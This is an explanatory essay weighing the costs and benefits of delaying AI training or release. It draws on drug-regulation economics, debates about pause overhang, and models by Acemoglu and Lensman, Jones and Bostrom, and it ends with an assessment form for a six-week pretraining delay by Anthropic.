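Peltzman's result depends partly on how easily patients could use older drugs instead. If old and new drugs had been interchangeable, patients would have lost nothing by going without the new ones. His first estimate was that a 1% higher price reduced a new drug's market share by only 0.7%, which suggested that older drugs were poor substitutes. Because of errors in the data, the true effect could have been up to ten times larger, so he used values halfway between the two estimates.

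The study is better evidence about rules that require proof of usefulness than about rules that require proof of safety. Peltzman left drug safety to a separate study. The regulator had already used the older law to keep thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market. AI safety frameworks resemble that older law more closely, since companies use them to judge whether a model is dangerous and leave customers to decide whether it is useful.

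### A different standard for each disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug trials should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases. They used American data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from each kind of error, and looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. The 2015 version of the study explains that the expected harm includes harm to patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial, and why a trial should be larger when the decision will affect more people.

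For pancreatic cancer, the best design allowed a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of approving a drug that does not work, about ten times the usual 2.5%. These patients have little time and few other options, so missing a drug that works is much worse for them than trying one that doesn't. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best design allowed a 1.2% to 1.5% chance, which is stricter than usual.

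The same reasoning suggests that AI companies should be more cautious about more serious dangers. A small chance that a model could help someone start a pandemic may justify a long delay, while a small chance of bad investment advice probably does not. The expected benefits matter too, and they are harder to estimate for a general-purpose model than for a drug that treats one disease.

### Where AI differs from a drug

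A patient who takes an experimental cancer drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, but an AI model can harm people who never used it. For example, criminals could use a model to attack a hospital and harm its patients. Those people did not accept the risk, and the AI company's customers may not notice the harm. The argument that patients should be free to take their chances with a drug is therefore weaker when applied to an AI company's customers.

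It also weakens Huang's argument about market forces. In Peltzman's data, 16 drugs that experts considered ineffective or poor value lost an average of 12.9% of their market share each year. Doctors could see that the drugs were disappointing and prescribe something else. Customers can likewise leave an AI company if its model writes bad software, but they have less reason to leave if the model works well for them while helping somebody else attack a stranger.

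A regulator can take a harmful drug off sale and prevent further injuries. An AI company can also switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recover weights that people have already downloaded. A drug regulator makes many decisions, and it can get some wrong and still do good overall if the good drugs save more people than the bad ones harm. But an AI catastrophe may be so severe that society gets no chance to learn from it.

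Other differences between drugs and AI models mean that people lose less by waiting for a model. Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law delayed new drugs by two years or more, while most AI delays with a known schedule have lasted weeks. A good drug can also remain useful for decades, but a successor often replaces an AI model within months, which limits how much customers lose by waiting for any one model.

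### Does a pause store up progress?

Some critics argue that a pause can make AI more dangerous. While companies wait, chips improve and researchers find better training methods. When the pause ends, companies can use these improvements at once, and their models may become much more capable very quickly. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that such a jump would leave people much less time to examine what AI is doing, find out how to improve it and intervene.

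How much potential builds up depends on the length of the pause. A comment on *Against argument from overhang risk* imagines a three-year pause in which Nvidia releases three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. The same money would then buy

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing power.

At that rate, a six-week pause would add only about 17%. The example also assumes a new generation every year. If each took two years, the three-year gain would be eightfold.

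A jump also requires companies to catch up quickly after the pause, and AI Impacts considers it an open question whether they would. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* concluded that there were no earlier cases of a full catch-up. The discussion of that post identified land speed records, and perhaps the US navy between the world wars, as partial exceptions. AI may be different, because companies would keep improving chips for other uses during a pause in AI training.

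Even if companies progress faster after pausing, the pause may still leave more time for safety work. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that this rebound is a side effect of the delay, and that critics need to show why it would outweigh the delay. Suppose a company would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months without a pause. If it pauses for 12 months and its stored-up progress then lets it finish in 15, the capability arrives after 27 months, giving safety researchers three more months. But they spend the first 12 months with older models and have nine fewer months to study the new ones as they develop. Whether they are better off depends on how much they can learn from the older models.

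Another disagreement is about how speed affects risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that resumes development with more computing power after a pause. The company passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster, so it spends less time exposed to their risks. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the model's measure of accumulated risk during the wait, but lowers the risk accumulated afterwards by 0.201. The same pause increases total risk if it begins after about month 13, because the company then has a more dangerous AI system while it waits. Pausing would look less favourable in the model if monthly risk rose more than in proportion to speed. For example, if moving twice as fast made each month three times as dangerous, passing through a stage in half the time would increase that stage's total risk by half.

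Bostrom prefers a late pause. He would move quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready, then wait for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers could learn most from the real system. His argument assumes that a company can keep the finished system safely contained while studying it. If someone might steal the system, or if it might escape, an early pause looks better.

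Overhang is a more serious objection to a long international pause than to the short delays companies have made so far. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that everyone obeys. In that model, the time a violator would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, so inspectors would have about half as long to discover a violation and respond before it changed who was ahead.

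## Working out whether a delay was worth it

A delay is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs what people lose by waiting. In symbols, it passes if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *B* × *t* + *R*

where

- *p*₀ is the chance of a serious harm without the delay, and *p*₁ is the chance with it;
- *H* is the size of that harm in money;
- *B* is the benefit people lose each week, compared with the best system they can use instead;
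- *t* is the number of weeks for which they lose it;
- *R* is the harm that rivals add because of the delay, for example by attracting customers to a less safe model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals could use a model to do $500 billion of damage, and that the public loses $0.5 billion for each week without it. If rivals add no harm, a six-week delay costs 0.5 × 6 = $3 billion. It is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the damage by more than

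3 / 500 = 0.6 percentage points.

If rivals add $2 billion of harm, the cost rises to $5 billion and the delay has to cut the chance by more than 1.0 percentage point.

The fall in risk is the hardest part to estimate. Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the risk. By the same reasoning, *p*₁ depends on what people do during the delay.

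Only the weeks that users wait count towards *t*. If a company postpones training by six weeks but later makes up four of them, users wait two weeks. The delay then costs $1 billion, and a fall in risk of 0.2 percentage points is enough to justify it.

### The value of finding out

A company may also wait in order to learn whether its model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it is, and that releasing a dangerous model would certainly cause the $500 billion of damage. Six weeks of extra tests would catch half of all dangerous models, and the company would repair or withhold any model that failed. The tests are then worth

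0.02 × 0.50 × 500 = $5 billion,

which is more than the $3 billion cost of waiting. If they would catch only a fifth of dangerous models, they are worth $2 billion and the company should not wait. The break-even point is 30%.

This value depends on the company acting on the results. If it would release the model anyway, the tests prevent nothing. False alarms reduce the value too, but often not by much. If the tests wrongly flag 10% of safe models, and each false alarm costs another four weeks, the expected cost rises by

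0.98 × 0.10 × 4 × 0.5 = about $0.2 billion.

Being able to end a delay early can matter more. If the tests give a clear answer within two weeks nine times out of ten, and take six weeks otherwise, the average delay is 2.4 weeks and costs $1.2 billion. At that cost, the tests are worth running even if they catch only a fifth of dangerous models. A company that announces a six-week delay and sticks to it whatever the tests find gives up this saving.

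### Which figures change the answer

The table starts from the case in which the tests catch half of dangerous models, and changes one figure at a time:

| Figure | Starting value | Waiting stops being worthwhile if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 2% | below 1.2% |
| Share of dangerous models the tests catch | 50% | below 30% |
| Size of the harm | $500 billion | below $300 billion |
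| Benefit lost each week | $0.5 billion | above $0.83 billion |
| Weeks lost | 6 | above 10 |
| Harm added by rivals | none | above $2 billion |

People disagree far more about the danger than about the cost of waiting. One expert might put the chance that a model is dangerous at 0.1% and another at 10%, which makes the same tests worth anything from $0.25 billion to $25 billion. Economists' estimates of the public's loss might range only from $0.3 billion to $0.7 billion a week, or $1.8 billion to $4.2 billion for a six-week delay. Better evidence about the danger will usually help more in deciding whether a delay was worth it than a better estimate of lost benefits.

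When nobody can agree on the probabilities, one option is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this method to safety rules. It compares each rule with what a fully informed planner would have done under 13 possible versions of the technology, then picks the rule whose worst shortfall is smallest.

In the testing example, a company that releases at once ends up $2 billion worse off than if it had waited, if the tests would have caught half of dangerous models, while a company that waits ends up $1 billion worse off than if it had released, if the tests catch only a fifth. Waiting therefore has the smaller worst regret. But if the tests might catch nothing, the worst regret from waiting rises to $3 billion, and releasing at once becomes the better choice. The method doesn't require people to agree on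 probabilities, but they can still disagree about which possibilities to include.

Including human extinction changes the scale of the calculation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million or so that American agencies use as the value of a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. For 340 million Americans, cutting the chance that they all die by one in a million is worth

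340 million × $10 million / 1 million = $3.4 billion,

which alone would justify the six-week delay.

Almost any delay that lowers the risk of extinction would pass this test, so the benefits have to be on the same scale. If a system ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, a six-week delay would cost about 7.1 million lives, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. To save more lives than it costs, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by

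7.1 million / 8.2 billion = 0.09 percentage points.

If a comparison counts both the lives an AI system might save and the lives that might be lost if it caused extinction, the value assigned to a life doesn't affect the result, because it appears on both sides. Someone who counts only one side can get almost any answer.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: waiting in order to learn

Economists and philosophers have built fuller models of this choice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, every industry using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back.

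Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. In one worked example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%. An industry should switch to the new technology once the gain from using it exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. With these figures, even the safest industries should wait about 18 years, and it takes about 40 years for every industry to switch.

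It can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. If the new technology raises growth by 1.8 percentage points a year instead of 0.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful, so industries have more reason to be sure it is safe before adopting it.

These long waits depend on people learning about the danger simply as time passes. If people learn mainly by using the technology, slow adoption also slows learning, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trying it in a few industries first might be better. The new technology in their example also starts out no better than the old one, so industries lose nothing by waiting at first, whereas customers waiting for a better AI model lose something from the first day. The 40-year figure is therefore a poor guide to AI policy, but the reasoning supports a short delay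 when a company expects to learn something and could not undo the release.

### Jones: growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth

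10% / 1% = 10 years of consumption.

Jones puts the current American figure at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, they should use AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, which carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, because 10 / 2 = 5 is already below 6.

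Jones then looks at a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting growth of 10% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| How fast extra consumption loses its value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives greatly raise the acceptable risk because they offset the risk of death directly, while each extra dollar adds less to well-being than the last. In the middle row, even unlimited consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

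People in this model either take the gamble or refuse it for good. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety work is still lowering the risk. His figures therefore apply once waiting has stopped helping, and they don't show whether another six weeks would be useful. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. An error in the code affected the original results, and after it was corrected in August 2025, some pauses proved worthwhile after all.

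### Bostrom: safety progress against deaths while waiting

Bostrom includes the length of the wait. His life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years correspond to yearly death rates of 1 in 40 before superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 after a safe launch. Safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk saves more expected years of life than people lose by dying in the meantime. The best wait in years is

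(1 / *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk at the start, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after a safe launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, *r* is 0.693 and the best wait is

(1 / 0.693) × ln[0.20 × (0.025 + 0.693) / (0.025 − 0.0007)] = 2.6 years.

By then the risk has fallen to about 3.4%. Other starting points give very different answers:

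| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

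The results depend heavily on whether people alive today could live that long, and on how much they value distant years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best. If people also value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years.

Bostrom also finds that responding to test results is better than fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 but cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

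### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what people gain by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model they gain knowledge, in Bostrom's they gain safety, and in Jones's original model they gain nothing. Applying the models to AI requires knowing how fast safety work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

None of the models includes a competitor who might overtake whoever waits, so in effect they set *R* to zero. Bostrom discusses competition separately, and finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use its lead for extra precautions, since such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

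### The company's calculation and the public's

A company bears only part of the harm its model might do and receives only part of the benefit. Take the tests that catch half of dangerous models. Suppose the company would pay for 5% of any damage and earns 30% of the benefit from releasing the model on time. It would also lose $1 billion in sales to a rival whose product is just as good:

| | Public | Company |
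|---|---|---|
| Value of the lower risk | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Benefit lost by waiting | $3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Sales lost to the rival | none, since the rival gains them | $1 billion |
| Gain or loss from waiting | gain of $2 billion | loss of $1.65 billion |

The public would want the company to wait, but its shareholders would want it to release the model because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Once a disaster is big enough to make the shares worthless, a bigger one costs shareholders nothing extra.

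Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt a risky technology too soon when they ignore some of the damage it could do. With their figures, an industry in which a disaster would do damage worth four times its output should wait about 40 years before adopting the technology, but a firm that counted only half the damage would adopt it after about 29. They suggest taxing firms for the damage the firms ignore. Where regulators can't set a separate tax for each industry, they could let safer industries go ahead and make riskier ones wait until a set date. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it released Astra but restricted its hacking functions.

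A company can also be too cautious. Suppose a model could cause $20 billion of harm, the company would have to pay for all of it, and waiting would cut the chance of harm by 1 percentage point. Waiting would then reduce the expected harm, and the company's expected bill, by $0.2 billion. If the company earns only 5% of the $3 billion benefit from releasing the model on time, and no rival would take its customers, waiting costs it $0.15 billion. The company will therefore wait, although the public would lose a $3 billion benefit to avoid $0.2 billion of expected harm. Fear of lawsuits could lead a company to delay a very beneficial model in this way.

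Even executives who fear for their own lives may take too much risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. He concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. A technique could, for example, make a launch safe enough to tempt someone who would otherwise have waited.

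Outsiders can't simply use the company's figures to calculate whether a delay was worth it for the public. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) proposes a cap, which can change over time, on how fast a company may expand a technology. The cap gives the public the best protection in the worst case, whatever the company learns or wants. But it may sacrifice large benefits when the company is careful and the technology is safe.

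Lifland wants governments to be able to block releases and internal training. He expects this to involve disputed judgements and "many huge problems", but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

### Future generations, irreversible harm and who decides

People can agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether a delay was right. Much depends on whether *H* includes people not yet born. If civilisation could last another million years, a one-year delay would lose about a millionth of that future, so it would be worth having if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, when he counted future people as well as present ones.

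In Jones's model, the effect of putting more weight on the future depends on whether AI lengthens lives. Suppose AI brings unlimited consumption and the value of extra consumption falls off fairly fast. Giving the future more weight then lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because future generations live longer too. But this result assumes a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If people can wait and still have the longer lives later, future generations lose little from a delay and gain a great deal from a lower risk of extinction.

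However, caution can be justified without counting future people. In his later paper, Jones gives them no weight and still finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers. Counting them also makes little difference when society would recover from the danger, as it would from a wave of bank fraud.

The value of a delay also depends on whether the company can limit the harm after release. Suppose it could switch off a misused model quickly enough to prevent 90% of the $500 billion damage. That leaves $50 billion, so cutting the chance of harm by 1 percentage point is worth only $0.5 billion, too little to justify the six-week delay. If the company has published the weights, it can't switch off every copy, so the full $500 billion counts. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since some patients may die before a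 treatment arrives.

Jones notes that in his models, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than his figures suggest.

The calculation also adds up different people's gains and losses. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. In his analysis, giving extra weight to the worst off therefore usually shortens the best delay. Jones also expects poor people to accept bigger gambles for higher living standards. But someone who thinks nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their consent would reject some launches even if the total gains exceeded the total losses.

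A company could correctly calculate whether a delay is worth it and still lack the authority to decide for everyone. An elected government has a better claim to that authority, though it may know less about the model and may neglect people in other countries. Who has the authority matters most when the danger is to people who are not the company's customers.

### An assessment form, filled in for Anthropic's six-week delay

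The entries describe the situation in early December 2026, before the delay had ended. The form leaves unknown answers open instead of recording the risk or cost as zero.

| Question | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company delay? | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | Known |
| How long is the delay? | At least six weeks; the exact planned start is not public | Partly known |
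| Why? | To improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, with no incident behind it | Company's account |
| Did a written rule require it? | Probably not | Inferred from the policy |
| How much later will users get the model (*t*)? | No release date is public | Unknown |
| How much later will dangerous capabilities arrive? | Two to three days, by the AI Futures Project's median estimate | Estimated |
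| What is the company doing with the time? | It moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment; results are not public | Partly known |
| What would show that the work is finished? | Amodei wants satisfactory progress but has not published a measure | Unknown |
| What do people lose each week (*B*)? | Any advantage of the new model over current ones, which stay on sale | Amount unknown |
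| How much harm do rivals add (*R*)? | None is publicly known to have matched the delay; any added harm is unmeasured | Unknown |
| How large is the possible harm (*H*)? | It depends on what the new model can do | Unknown |
| How far does the risk fall (*p*₀ − *p*₁)? | No before-and-after test results are public | Unknown |
| How far would it have to fall? | 0.2 percentage points if users wait two weeks, or 0.6 if they wait six, with *H* = $500 billion, *B* = $0.5 billion and *R* = 0 | Invented figures |
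| Who decided? | The company | Known |
| Was it worth it? | Too early to tell. The public's loss is probably small, but the gain depends on security and alignment work that outsiders can't yet check | Provisional |
| What evidence would help most? | The original training schedule, results of outside attempts to steal the weights before and after the delay, and the new model's release date | Not public |
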